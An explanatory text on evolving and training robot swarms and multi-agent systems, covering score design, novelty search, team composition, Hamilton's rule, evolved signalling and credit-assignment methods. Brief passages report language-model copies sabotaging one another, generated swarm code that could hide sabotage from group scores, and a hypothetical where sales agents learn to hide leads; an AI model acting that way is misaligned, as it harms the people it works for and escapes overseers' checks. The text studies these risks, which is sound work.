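
Much of this approach goes back to the Swarm-bots project of the early 2000s, which developed small robots that could grip each other and move as one machine. The robots had to find each other before they could connect. In *Evolving Aggregation Behaviors in a Swarm of Robots* (2003), Trianni, Groß and colleagues evolved controllers for this in simulation. Each robot emitted a constant tone and could hear others up to 50 centimetres away. The score was higher the closer the robots were to the centre of their group.

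The researchers always evolved controllers with five robots, and one kind of controller came to depend on that number. Pairs of robots soon broke up, but clusters of three or more held together. Five robots can't form two clusters of three, so all five ended up in one cluster. With 10 or 20 robots, several stable clusters formed and stayed apart.

Other controllers produced loose clusters that kept moving and merged when they met. These worked with up to 20 robots, the largest group tested. But with five robots they scored lower, because the robots were less tightly packed. An overseer who chose the highest-scoring controller would have picked one that failed in larger groups.

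Dorigo, Trianni and colleagues (2004), in *Evolving Self-Organizing Behaviors for a Swarm-bot*, removed this shortcut by varying the group between four and eight robots from run to run. A score that rewarded only closeness often produced robots that gathered and then spun on the spot, so they multiplied closeness by a measure of how straight the robots were driving. All 20 repetitions produced robots that gathered, and half of the final controllers also worked very well in larger groups. The best of these worked with up to 40 robots, forming clusters that drifted slowly across the arena and picked up stragglers.

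The scores recorded during evolution were slightly too high. Each controller had only eight runs, so the winners' scores were partly due to luck. When the researchers tested the best controllers 200 more times, their average scores fell a little. Such a drop is expected when the top scorer is picked from many noisy tests, so the winner needs retesting before its score can be trusted.

In a second experiment, four s-bots started joined in a line, with their wheels pointing in different directions. A sensor in each robot measured how hard and from which side the others were pulling on it. The score was the distance the group travelled as a share of the distance one robot could have covered alone at full speed. The best controllers from the 20 repetitions averaged between 0.56 and 0.81.

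The evolved rule made each robot turn towards the pull, and turn faster if the pull was strong. If three robots face north and one faces south, the one facing south senses the strongest pull and turns first. The same rule worked for eight robots joined in a star, and for eight joined in a chain by flexible links.

The controller also steered the robots around obstacles, although the training arena had none and the score didn't measure obstacle avoidance. When a robot hits a wall, its sensor registers the wall's push as a pull from the other robots, so the robot turns away. The links between the robots pass the force on to the rest of the group. The researchers discovered this useful side effect only by testing the robots in conditions that the score had never covered.

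### A controller made of four numbers

The s-bots had eleven or more sensor readings in the gathering tasks. Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, solved the same problem with robots that have no memory, do no arithmetic and have one binary sensor, which detects whether another robot is straight ahead. The controller consists of four numbers, the speeds of the left and right wheels for each of the sensor's two readings.

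With only four wheel speeds to set, the researchers could test a full grid of controllers instead of evolving one. They allowed each speed 21 values, from full reverse to full forward, which gives 21⁴ = 194,481 controllers, and ran each one 100 times with ten simulated robots. The same grid for the 36 numbers of the light-seeking swarm would contain about 4 × 10⁴⁷ controllers, so a designer has to search selectively and may miss the best one.

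Under the winning controller, a robot drives backwards in a clockwise circle until it detects another robot, then spins clockwise on the spot until it no longer detects one. This works better than the obvious rule of driving straight towards a detected robot.

The geometry is easiest to follow with one moving robot and one that stands still. Each time the moving robot detects the other, it turns a little, and this shifts the centre of its circle closer to the other robot. If *d* is the distance from that centre to the stationary robot, the distance after the turn is

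*d*′ = √(*d*² − 4*Rr*),

where *R* is the radius of the circle and *r* the radius of the stationary robot. For e-pucks, *R* is about 14.5 centimetres and *r* is 3.7. Starting from 50 centimetres, the first turn reduces the distance to 47.8. After at most ten laps of about eight seconds each, the robots meet.

Larger groups are much harder to analyse, even with such a simple controller. Gauci and colleagues had no proof for more than two robots. Later mathematical work disproved their argument for two moving robots and gave a different controller that provably brings two together. It also showed that no controller of this kind can gather the robots for every group size and every starting arrangement.

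In experiments, though, the original controller gathered the robots into a single cluster in all 100 simulated runs with 100 robots, and the method also worked with 1,000. In 30 trials with 40 real e-pucks, 98.6% of the robots ended up in one cluster. The sensor needs a long range. Gauci and colleagues proved that no controller can guarantee success with a limited range, because every type of controller has some starting arrangement from which robots lose sight of each other for good.

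### When the score gives no direction

An evolutionary search can select better controllers only if their scores differ. If the score counts items brought to a store and all 100 random controllers in the first generation deliver nothing, every controller scores 0 and picking the best 20 is the same as picking 20 at random. Researchers call this the *bootstrap problem*. The algorithm may run for many generations without finding a controller that scores above 0.

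*Deception* is the opposite problem, in which the scores do differ but lead the search towards a dead end. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, explain that this typically happens when the score doesn't reward the intermediate steps towards the best solution. They expect it to be common in swarms because so many robots interact. The s-bots that gathered and spun on the spot had reached such a dead end.

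Both kinds of problem occur in a task where robots slowly run out of energy and have to share a charging station that serves one robot at a time. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) describes two places where the search gets stuck in this task.

In the first, no robot moves. Standing still saves energy, so the robots last slightly longer than robots that drive around without finding the charger, but they all eventually run out and the swarm scores about 0.04. After 50 generations, almost every search guided by the score had still not got past this behavior. The search has the same difficulty getting started as in a bootstrap problem, though this is not a pure case because standing still earns a small score.

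In the second, a robot finds the charger and never leaves, all the others run out of energy, and the swarm scores about 0.38. An overseer watching only the score would see it rise more than ninefold and might conclude that the robots were learning to share. To improve further, the robot has to leave the charger, but leaving helps little until the other robots can find the charger and take turns.

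Designers can often fix such problems by rewriting the score, as Dorigo and colleagues did when they added a reward for driving straight. Kuckling points out that the result then depends on the designer's expertise. The designer has to watch the robots, recognise the dead end and know what to reward instead. Breaking the task into easier stages has the same drawback.

### Rewarding what is new

*Novelty search* ignores the score while it searches. It selects controllers that make the swarm behave differently from the swarms it has already tested. The designer first decides how to describe a swarm's behaviour as a short list of numbers, such as how much the robots move and how much energy they have left on average. The algorithm keeps an archive of the descriptions it has seen and rates each new one by

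ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*x*, μᵢ), for *i* = 1 to *k*.

Here *x* is the new description, μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar ones found so far, and dist is the distance between two descriptions. If *k* is 3 and the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. The rest of the evolutionary loop stays the same.

In the charging task, a swarm that stands still is novel only the first time it appears. After that, any swarm that moves is more novel, and a swarm whose robots leave the charger is more novel than another whose robots stay. By generation 50, every version of novelty search in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* had moved beyond swarms that stood still, and by generation 250, every version had found better solutions than the search guided by score. Gomes and colleagues also found that novelty search did about as well as ordinary evolution on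 tasks without deception, and that it produced a wide variety of solutions, some with simpler networks.

Novelty search applies no pressure towards the goal, so it can spend much of its time on behaviour that is new but useless, and somebody still has to score the results to find the good ones. Hybrid methods restore some of that pressure. One adds the novelty and the score together, and another allows only swarms above a minimum score to reproduce, raising the minimum as the search goes on. Gomes and colleagues found that both could improve on novelty search alone.

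The designer's judgement matters here too, because the designer decides what counts as different behaviour. A very detailed description of behaviour makes almost everything look new, so the search spends its time on irrelevant variations, while a crude description makes different behaviours look the same. For example, if the description recorded only the robots' average energy, a swarm in which one robot monopolises the charger could look much like one whose robots share it badly.

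### Controllers that people can read

AutoMoDe, a family of methods from the IRIDIA laboratory, builds controllers from parts that people have written and named, so the controllers are much easier to interpret than an evolved neural network.

Its first version, Vanilla, has six behaviours: explore, stop, move towards light, move away from light, move towards other robots and move away from them. It also has six conditions for switching between behaviours. Three test whether the floor is black, grey or white, two depend on the number of robots nearby, and one triggers at random with a fixed probability. The algorithm assembles these modules into a *finite state machine*, a diagram in which each state is a behaviour and each arrow is a condition for moving to another state. A machine can have up to four states, with up to four arrows leaving each.

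Ten times a second, the robot carries out its current behaviour and then checks the condition on each arrow leading out of that behaviour. If one condition is met, the robot switches, and if several are met, it picks one of them at random. In a two-state example from Francesca and colleagues, the robot moves towards other robots until the floor under it is black, and then stops. While stopped, it has a one-in-four chance at each step of moving towards the others again, and it also does so if the floor turns grey. Anyone reading this rule can see that a stopped robot will usually stay put for less than a second.

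To find a controller, Vanilla creates many machines at random and tests them on one starting arrangement after another. It drops a machine as soon as a statistical test shows that it is clearly worse than another, and uses the remaining runs to test the others. As in evolution, every robot gets the same controller and only the swarm's result counts.

Francesca and colleagues compared these methods with human designers. Five doctoral students who worked on swarm robotics each invented a task for 20 robots, without knowing which methods would take part. Each student then designed controllers for two tasks invented by others. For one task they could write any program, and for the other they could use only Vanilla's modules. The designers and the algorithms worked in the same simulator, and the researchers then compared their controllers on real robots.

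Vanilla did better than both EvoStick's neural networks and the students who could write any program, but worse than the students who used its modules. Because those students and Vanilla worked with the same modules, the researchers concluded that Vanilla's weakness was its search algorithm. They replaced it with a stronger one, and the new version, Chocolate, outperformed both Vanilla and the human designers. Five students and five tasks are a small sample, but the experiment shows that a readable controller doesn't have to perform worse than a neural network.

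The modules limit what a swarm can learn, because a finite state machine can only combine behaviours somebody has prepared, whereas a neural network can link any sensor reading to any movement. Kuckling warns that if the set of modules is too narrow, the method works only for the tasks its designer had in mind. If the designer has to write new modules for each new task, the method is no longer really automatic.

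Readable rules also don't make the swarm's behaviour predictable. Gauci's controller can be described in one sentence, yet its inventors still made a mistake in their mathematical analysis of two robots. But when a swarm with a readable controller does something odd, a person can look up which rule a robot was following.

### Foundation models as designers

A more recent proposal is to have AI write the controllers as ordinary computer code. *Foundation models* are neural networks trained on very large datasets that can process and generate text, images or video. The most widely used are large language models. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026), in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, suggest that a person could describe the desired collective behaviour in words or sketches and have a model turn the description into a program for the individual robot.

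The model can write code without a numerical score to optimise, but its users still have to find out what a swarm running the code will do. Strobel and colleagues don't expect the first program to be right, noting that these models are typically not trained to reason about how individual behaviour leads to collective results. They therefore propose a loop much like the evolutionary one. After a check for syntax errors, a simulator runs the swarm, and the result is scored, or judged by a person or a model that can analyse video. The model that wrote the program then uses this feedback to revise it.

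A language model differs from an evolutionary algorithm mainly in how it produces the next candidate. The algorithm alters numbers at random, while the model can use a description of what went wrong, such as "the robots form two clusters that never meet". The model might therefore need far fewer attempts than the 9,000 runs of the light-seeking search, although Strobel and colleagues give no measurements of this. They expect some of the work designers once did on scores to return as work on prompts.

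The article by Strobel and colleagues is a viewpoint and contains no experiments. It refers readers to two working systems: LLM2Swarm, which the three had built earlier, and GenSwarm, which uses language models to write and deploy programs for groups of robots. Strobel and colleagues call for systematic comparisons of different models and prompting methods. The experiment with the five students would be a good template, because it tested every method on the same robots and on tasks that none of the methods had been designed for.

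Generated code also carries a security risk that a random list of network weights hardly poses. Strobel and colleagues warn that it could contain a security hole that lets an attacker take over the swarm, or instructions that sabotage other robots. The group score would not reveal such code if it stayed inactive during the tests.

When a model writes a program before the mission, a person can inspect it. Strobel and colleagues would also like robots to carry models and write new programs on the spot, for example when a rescue robot reaches a staircase it has no routine for climbing. Nobody could check these programs before the robots used them. As a compromise, the researchers suggest preparing templates in advance and letting the robots adjust only a few settings during the mission.

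## Should agents be selected by the group's result or their own?

Most evolutionary methods for swarms use teams of identical robots and select teams by their group score. A designer can instead mix different robots in a team, breed from the best individual robots rather than the best teams, or do both. The best combination depends mainly on how much the task requires the robots to help each other, and some combinations produce robots that don't help at all.

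### What happens to a helpful act

Suppose one member of a ten-member team does something helpful, such as clearing an obstacle. The act takes 1 point from the helper and produces 3 points, which all ten members share equally. The helper gets 0.3 back, so it loses 0.7 overall. The other nine gain 2.7 between them, and the team as a whole gains 2. The table shows the scores when several members each help once.

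| Helpers in the team | Each helper's score | Each non-helper's score | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 10 | 2 | – | 20 |

In any mixed team, a non-helper scores 1 point more than a helper, because both receive the same share and only the helper gives up a point. An algorithm that selects individuals by their own scores will therefore keep more non-helpers, and helping will die out. The average score can fall from 2 to 0, even though the algorithm favours high scorers in every generation.

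If the algorithm selects whole teams, a team with nine helpers beats a team with five by 18 to 10, so helping becomes more common. But the one non-helper in the winning team is as likely to reproduce as its teammates, so team selection removes non-helpers slowly.

In a team of clones, all ten robots share one controller, so either all of them help or none do. Each robot scores 2 if all help and 0 if none do, so the algorithm selects the helpful controller whether it compares robots or teams. A lone non-helper among nine helpers would score 2.7, but no change to the shared controller can produce one.

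### Four ways to breed a team

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested all the combinations on simulated teams of ten robots, each two centimetres wide. The robots had to push tokens to a white wall. One robot could push a small token, but a large one needed at least two. The algorithm bred each new team in one of four ways:

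- **Clone team, individual selection.** Pick two robots by their own scores, make one new controller from theirs, and copy it into all ten members.
- **Clone team, team selection.** Do the same, but pick two teams by their total scores.
- **Mixed team, individual selection.** Pick a new pair of robots by their own scores for each of the ten members.
- **Mixed team, team selection.** For each member, pick two teams by their total scores and then a random robot from each.

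A robot's or team's chance of being a parent was proportional to its score. Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations. The researchers ran every combination 20 times on each of three tasks.

In the first task, all the tokens were small, and each earned 1 point for the robot that delivered it. Mixed teams under individual selection did best, delivering every token in most tests. They had an advantage because 100 mixed teams contained 1,000 different controllers, while 100 clone teams contained only 100. When both kinds of team had the same number of controllers and tests per controller, the mixed teams' lead over the clone teams disappeared. Mixed teams under team selection still did worst, because a good controller could be stuck in a bad team and a bad one could benefit from good teammates.

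The second task had only large tokens. Each earned 1 point for every member of the team, as if nobody knew which robots had pushed it. The top scores of clone teams were up to 70% higher than those of mixed teams. In another version, the researchers again equalised the number of controllers and tests, and gave 5 points to each of the two robots that pushed a large token. Mixed teams then did better under individual selection than under team selection, but clones stayed ahead of both. This may be because a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners, which change every generation, while a clone only has to work with copies of itself.

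The third task used six small tokens and four large ones, with the original scoring. A large token earned the team 10 points and a small one earned 1, but a robot could get ahead of its teammates only by delivering small tokens. Clone teams again scored highest. Mixed teams under individual selection delivered most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones, while the other three combinations favoured large tokens.

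To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers evolved mixed teams under individual selection and changed the reward partway through. For the first 300 generations, the two robots that pushed a large token received 5 points each, and the teams came to favour large tokens. The researchers then split the same 10 points equally among all ten members. By generation 500, the robots favoured small tokens and the team score had fallen. The tokens and their total value hadn't changed, so the shift came from how the points were divided. The robots still delivered some large tokens because their simple controllers couldn't reliably distinguish the two sizes.

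Waibel and colleagues recommend mixed teams with individual selection for tasks that need no cooperation, and clone teams for tasks that do. Clone teams are also the safe choice when the designer doesn't know how much cooperation a task needs, though the population should then contain many teams so that the search covers enough controllers. For tasks like these, they advise against mixed teams with team selection.

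Specialisation is the main reason to want a mixed team, but none of the three tasks rewarded it. The light-seeking swarm did evolve two specialised controllers under a single group score. One list of numbers described both controllers, so a successful pair stayed together. In the token experiments, however, the algorithm for mixed teams broke up every winning team and spread its members' controllers over new teams. Selection by the group's result can therefore work for a mixed team if the next generation inherits the whole combination.

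### Hamilton's rule

Evolutionary biologists had studied the same problem long before, because animals also help others at a cost to themselves. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that such behaviour spreads when

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the others and *r* is their relatedness to the helper. In these robot teams, *r* is the chance that a randomly chosen teammate is the helper's clone.

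The helpful act in the example has *c* = 0.7 and *b* = 2.7, so it spreads if *r* is greater than 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26. In a randomly mixed team, *r* is 0 and the left side of the rule is −0.7. In a clone team, *r* is 1 and the left side is 2, which is what each clone gains when all ten help. Helping can also spread in a partly cloned team. It dies out if two of a robot's nine teammates are its clones (*r* = 0.22) but spreads if three are (*r* = 0.33). Counting points gives the same answer. With two clone teammates, three robots help and each gets back 0.9 for the 1 point it spends. With three clone teammates, four robots help and each gets back 1.2.

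*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on groups of eight simulated robots that collected food. A robot's controller determined whether it kept the reward for an item or shared it equally among the other seven. The study combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. Sharing became common whenever relatedness was higher than the cost-to-benefit ratio and rare whenever it was lower. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting point of 50%, and individual populations drifted up or down by chance.

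The rule's predictions were correct even though single mutations often had large effects, while its usual derivations assume small ones. But the experiment kept costs and benefits simple, because the value of one robot's sharing never depended on whether others shared. In contrast, a robot that pushes a large token alone achieves nothing. Without a known cost and benefit for each act, a designer can't calculate how many clones a team needs.

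### Signals that help, mislead or fade

Robots can also help by sharing information. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues put ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points for time at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

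The researchers evolved clone and mixed colonies for 500 generations, selecting either the best robots or the best colonies. Clone colonies selected by the colony's score evolved useful signals. In 12 of the 20 repetitions, robots lit up near the food and others approached the light. In the other eight, robots lit up near the poison, and in seven of these the others avoided the light. Signalling food worked better, averaging a score of 260 against 197. Yet none of these populations switched between the two systems in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have made the robots misread each other. Selection by the group score can leave a team with a convention that works but isn't the best available.

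In mixed colonies under individual selection, robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of 20 repetitions other robots were still attracted to the light. These colonies scored lower than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues call this signalling deceptive, although a controller with 30 connection weights has no intention to deceive. They suggest that the robots at first flashed at random. Since many robots gathered at the food, most of the light came from there, so approaching light led robots to food. Robots that later lit up elsewhere drew competitors away from the food.

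The ability to signal also raised scores in clone colonies under individual selection and in mixed colonies under colony selection. Among clones, colony selection gave better results than individual selection, whereas the choice had made no difference in the token experiments. One possible reason is that Floreano and colleagues bred only from the top 20%, which could favour a controller that gives a few of its copies excellent scores and the rest poor ones. But Waibel and colleagues found no such effect when they bred from the top 30%, so the cause remains unclear. In both experiments, clones selected on the team's result did at least as well as clones selected on their individual results.

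Robots can also evolve to withhold information. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) followed unrelated robots under individual selection in a similar arena. The blue light was most informative about the food's location in generation 16. After that, robots that stayed dark near the food did better, and by the last ten generations 61.5% of robots never lit up there. The signal didn't vanish completely, because other robots responded to the light less as it became less informative, so a robot lost less by lighting up near the food.

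All the robots in that study were unrelated, so it can't show the effect of relatedness. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) compared five levels of relatedness in groups of eight robots. As relatedness increased, the robots' blue light indicated the food more reliably and their scores tended to rise, although scores did not improve further between 0.75 and 1. Relatedness had no clear effect on the scores of robots that couldn't see blue light, which suggests that the improvement came from better signals.

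Populations of clones that signalled more scored higher, but populations of unrelated robots that signalled more scored lower. An overseer who only counted messages therefore could not have told whether the robots were helping or misleading each other.

Unrelated agents may still share information if sharing it benefits them directly. Torney, Berdahl and Couzin (2011), in *Signalling and the Evolution of Cooperative Foraging in Dynamic Environments*, simulated animals searching for drifting patches of food. A limited number of signallers could persist among unrelated animals even though signalling carried a penalty. A signaller attracts other animals to its area, and if it then loses the patch, any signallers among those animals can lead it back to the food.

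### Selection without a central score

In all these experiments, a central algorithm compared the robots and chose the parents. In *embodied evolution*, the robots do this themselves while they work. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) describes the loop that runs on each robot. The robot acts under its current controller and keeps its own score, such as the number of items it has collected. When it meets another robot, the two exchange copies of their controllers and often their scores. After a fixed time, or when its energy runs out, the robot selects one of the controllers it has received, changes it slightly at random and starts using it.

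Because this process continues after deployment, the swarm can adapt to unforeseen surroundings and keep learning when some robots break down. But a controller can spread only if its robot meets others, so one that seeks out other robots may spread without doing the task well. Scores are also noisy, since each new controller starts wherever the previous one left the robot.

In every study with a set task that Bredeche and colleagues reviewed, each robot scored only its own performance. This can reward the wrong behaviour when the task is collective. For example, robots that all head for the largest patch of food may bring less back to the nest than robots that spread out. Bredeche and colleagues also warn that such a swarm may adapt in ways its users don't want, and that users may be unable to monitor it closely when its autonomy is most useful.

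*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to conflicts between individual and group interests. If the best action for each robot is also the best for the group, the robots can reach a Nash equilibrium that is also the best collective outcome. If the two differ even slightly, the swarm may settle on a worse outcome, because controllers spread by beating other controllers, whether or not this helps the group.

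A designer can reduce the mismatch by basing each robot's score on what it adds to the group, but calculating that contribution exactly is infeasible in general. Relatedness can partly make up for an imperfect score, as it does in ant colonies. Robots that learn on their own have no central program to make them all clones, but they become related when they copy each other's controllers. Cazenille and colleagues cite experiments in which robots lowered their own chance of survival to help robots with which they shared information.

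Communication can also help, because robots that pool their observations can better estimate how the whole swarm is doing. But when signals evolve, competition between robots shapes them as it shapes other behaviour, and robots with conflicting interests may evolve signals that serve the group badly.

### Are copies of a language model clones?

Instances of one language model have the same weights, much as clone robots have the same controller. Identical weights alone don't make them cooperate. In Anthropic's experiments, copies shared their findings when they searched for security flaws but sabotaged one another when their tasks conflicted.

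The clone robots cooperated because the algorithm compared teams in which every member used the same controller, not because they recognised each other as copies. So a controller that didn't help always had nine partners that didn't help either.

Training a language model can remove this protection, so the choice between individual and group rewards can matter even when every instance is a copy. Many reinforcement learning methods make an action more likely if it brought a high reward to the instance that took it. In the example of the helpful act, helping lowers an instance's own reward by 0.7, whatever the other nine do. Training on each instance's own reward will therefore make helping rarer in all ten copies, although all ten would get a higher reward if they all helped. Training on the team's total will make helping more common, because each helpful act adds 2 to that total.

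Instances of the same model can also diverge after training. Cazenille and colleagues describe how developers give each language-model agent its task, identity and role in an initial prompt, and can assign different personas to make the agents behave differently. Two instances with the same weights may then pursue conflicting goals.

An operator can create competition between copies even without retraining the model. Suppose a company runs 100 sales agents on one model, each with its own prompt and notes. Every week it selects the ten agents with the highest individual sales and copies their prompts and notes to the other 90. An instruction to hide good leads from other agents could then spread through the group, even if total sales fell.

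The company could instead divide the agents into teams, give everyone in a team the same notes, and keep the notes of the team that sells the most. This is closer to a clone team under team selection, and an agent would no longer gain by hiding leads from its teammates. But the agents would be more likely to make the same mistakes, and teams might still hide leads from each other.

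## How can one group score be divided among the agents?

When all the agents share one controller, a designer can train it on the whole group score. If the agents run different controllers, or if each one learns from its own actions, dividing the score requires estimating how much each agent contributed. The simplest option is to skip this estimate and give every agent the full score as its reward. That can work well in a small team, but the reward becomes less informative as the team grows.

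### Why a shared score teaches slowly

Suppose the group score *G* is the sum of *n* agents' contributions, which vary from run to run independently of one another, each with variance σ². The total then has variance *n*σ². The covariance between one agent's contribution *x*ᵢ and the total is only σ², because the other contributions are unrelated to it. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

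corr(*x*ᵢ, *G*) = σ² / (σ × σ√*n*) = 1/√*n*.

The correlation is about 0.32 for ten agents and 0.1 for 100. For a group of 10,000, like the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, it would be 0.01. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in an agent's reward that the agent itself causes. In a team of 100, that share is 1%, and the rest comes from its teammates.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to detect this faint link. Over *m* runs, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√*m*. For a group of *n* agents, a true correlation of 1/√*n* therefore reaches twice the chance level only after about 4*n* runs, which is 40 runs for ten agents, 400 for 100 and 40,000 for 10,000. All the agents can learn from the same runs, but each run takes more resources when the group is larger.

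Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari measured the effect in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*. In one test, 20 agents each chose a bin for one item, and the aim was to use as few bins as possible without overfilling any. After 200 steps, agents that learned from the shared score used 7.84 bins on average, while agents whose rewards isolated each agent's own effect used 3.32. Simulated annealing, a standard search method with no learning agents, used 6.00, even though the researchers had tuned it more.

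A shared score also lets agents free-ride, which *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) calls the "lazy agent" problem. When an agent's teammates succeed in a given run, the shared reward reinforces whatever the agent was doing, even if it was idle. Over many runs, idleness does lower the agent's reward, because it lowers the group's total.

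### The difference reward

In 1999 David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed rewarding each agent for the difference it makes. The *difference reward* of agent *i* is

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ, *c*),

where *z* is what all the agents did, *z*₋ᵢ is what the others did, and *c* is a fixed default for agent *i*, such as doing nothing. In the simplest case, *D*ᵢ is the group score minus the score the group would have had without the agent.

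In the earlier example of ten robots that bring in 100 items, the tenth robot delivers only one. If the other nine would still have delivered 99 items without it, its difference reward is 100 − 99 = 1. If it clears obstacles for the others, and they would have delivered only eight items each without it, its difference reward is 100 − 72 = 28.

An action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the group score. To see why, suppose agent *i* switches from action *a* to action *b* while the others carry on as before. The term *G*(*z*₋ᵢ, *c*) doesn't depend on what agent *i* does, so it stays the same and cancels:

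*D*ᵢ(*b*) − *D*ᵢ(*a*) = *G*(*b*) − *G*(*a*).

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls rewards with this property "factored". The shared score is also trivially factored, as is any reward made by subtracting from *G* a quantity that the agent can't influence.

The subtraction removes noise that is present in the shared score. If contributions add up and the default contributes nothing, the teammates' terms cancel and *D*ᵢ equals *x*ᵢ, so its correlation with the agent's contribution is 1 for any team size. Few real tasks are this simple, because teammates also affect how much an agent's action is worth. Even so, *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, which treats the problem as one of signal and noise, concludes that agents usually learn far better from difference rewards than from the shared score.

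Every default gives a factored reward, but some defaults remove much more noise than others. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari modeled 100 people who each choose three of four music formats. One version of the reward compared each person's choice with choosing no format, as an economist might, and another compared it with choosing all four. They report that the second default did better by more than a factor of 100.

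The guarantee covers only one agent changing its action while the others keep theirs, which limits its use when agents have to act together. Suppose two robots stand beside a token worth 10 points that neither can move alone. If only one pushes, the token stays put and that robot's difference reward is 0, so neither has a reason to start. If both push, each has a difference reward of 10, since removing either one would leave the token where it was. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a 2016 method called D++ that deals with this by adding imagined copies of an agent and calculating what they would achieve.

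Difference rewards also have every fault of the group score they are calculated from. An agent that raises the score by cheating receives a large difference reward, because the group would have scored less without that agent.

### Three agents and two sites

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is another way to divide a score. Imagine the agents joining the group one at a time in a random order, each receiving the amount by which the score rises when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

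φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*G*(*S* with *i*) − *G*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include agent *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in *S*. The fraction with factorials is the chance that exactly those agents have joined before *i*.

Suppose the score counts the distinct sites that a team covers. Agents A and B both cover site 1, and agent C covers site 2, so the score is 2. Removing either A or B leaves the score at 2, because the other still covers site 1. Removing C lowers it to 1. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across the six possible joining orders. A adds 1 in the three orders where it joins before B and nothing in the other three, so its value is 0.5. C adds 1 in every order, so its value is 1.

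| | Shared reward | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (site 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B (site 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C (site 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the score. They do so in every game where an empty group scores 0, so they are the natural choice for dividing a payment.

The zeros for A and B mean that the group could lose either agent without losing a point, provided the other stays. If an overseer removed both, nobody would be at site 1 and the score would drop to 1. Both agents are active and do exactly what C does, but at a site where another agent is doing it too.

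A second agent at site 1 can be useful as a backup, but it earns credit only if the score includes days when the other agent there breaks down. Suppose each agent breaks down on one day in ten, independently of the others. Site 1 is then covered on 99% of days and site 2 on 90%, for an average score of 1.89. Removing A lowers this to 1.80, so A and B now each have a difference reward of 0.09, while C's is 0.9.

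A reward of 0 is useful for training. If a third site is empty, A can raise its difference reward from 0 to 1 by moving there, which also raises the group score from 2 to 3. But B has the same incentive, and if both move at once, site 1 is left empty, site 3 has two agents, and the score stays at 2.

Training an agent on its Shapley value can lead it to a choice that is worse for the group. Suppose site 1 is worth 3 points and B is already there, while another site, worth 1 point, is empty. If A joins B, they split the credit for site 1 and A's Shapley value is 1.5. If A goes to the empty site, its Shapley value is 1. An agent trained on Shapley values would therefore join B, although the group would score 3 that way and 4 if A went to the empty site. A's difference reward is 0 for joining B and 1 for going to the empty site, so it favours the empty site.

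Shapley values also require far more scores to calculate. Difference rewards for *n* agents require the actual score and *n* hypothetical ones. Exact Shapley values require the score of every possible subgroup, which means 1,024 scores for ten agents and about 10³⁰ for 100. Averaging over a random sample of joining orders requires fewer scores but gives only an estimate.

### COMA, a learned substitute for replays

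Both methods require scores for groups that never existed. In 2007 Tumer and Adrian Agogino obtained them by running an air-traffic simulator one extra time for each agent. Many tasks have no simulator that can return to an earlier moment, and extra runs cost money, so researchers looked for ways to learn the scores from experience.

The standard example is COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. COMA trains a *critic*, a neural network that predicts the team's future reward from the situation and everyone's actions. An agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction over all its possible actions. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) restate this average, the counterfactual baseline, in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. For an agent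 with a short list of actions, it is

*b*ᵢ = Σ π(*a*′) *Q*(*s*, *a*₋ᵢ, *a*′).

Here *s* is the situation, *a*₋ᵢ the teammates' actions, π(*a*′) the agent's probability of choosing action *a*′, and *Q* the critic's prediction. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the critic predicts team rewards of 10, 6 and 2 for them. The baseline is 5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 7, so the credits are 3, −1 and −5. Training therefore makes the first action more likely.

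Subtracting the baseline keeps the reward factored, because the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's actual choice. Wolpert and colleagues had already described the same comparison with an average action, which they called "aristocrat utility", and noted that the average can be hard to calculate. COMA added a network, called the critic, to predict it. The critic uses information about the whole team during training, but the agents don't need the critic afterwards.

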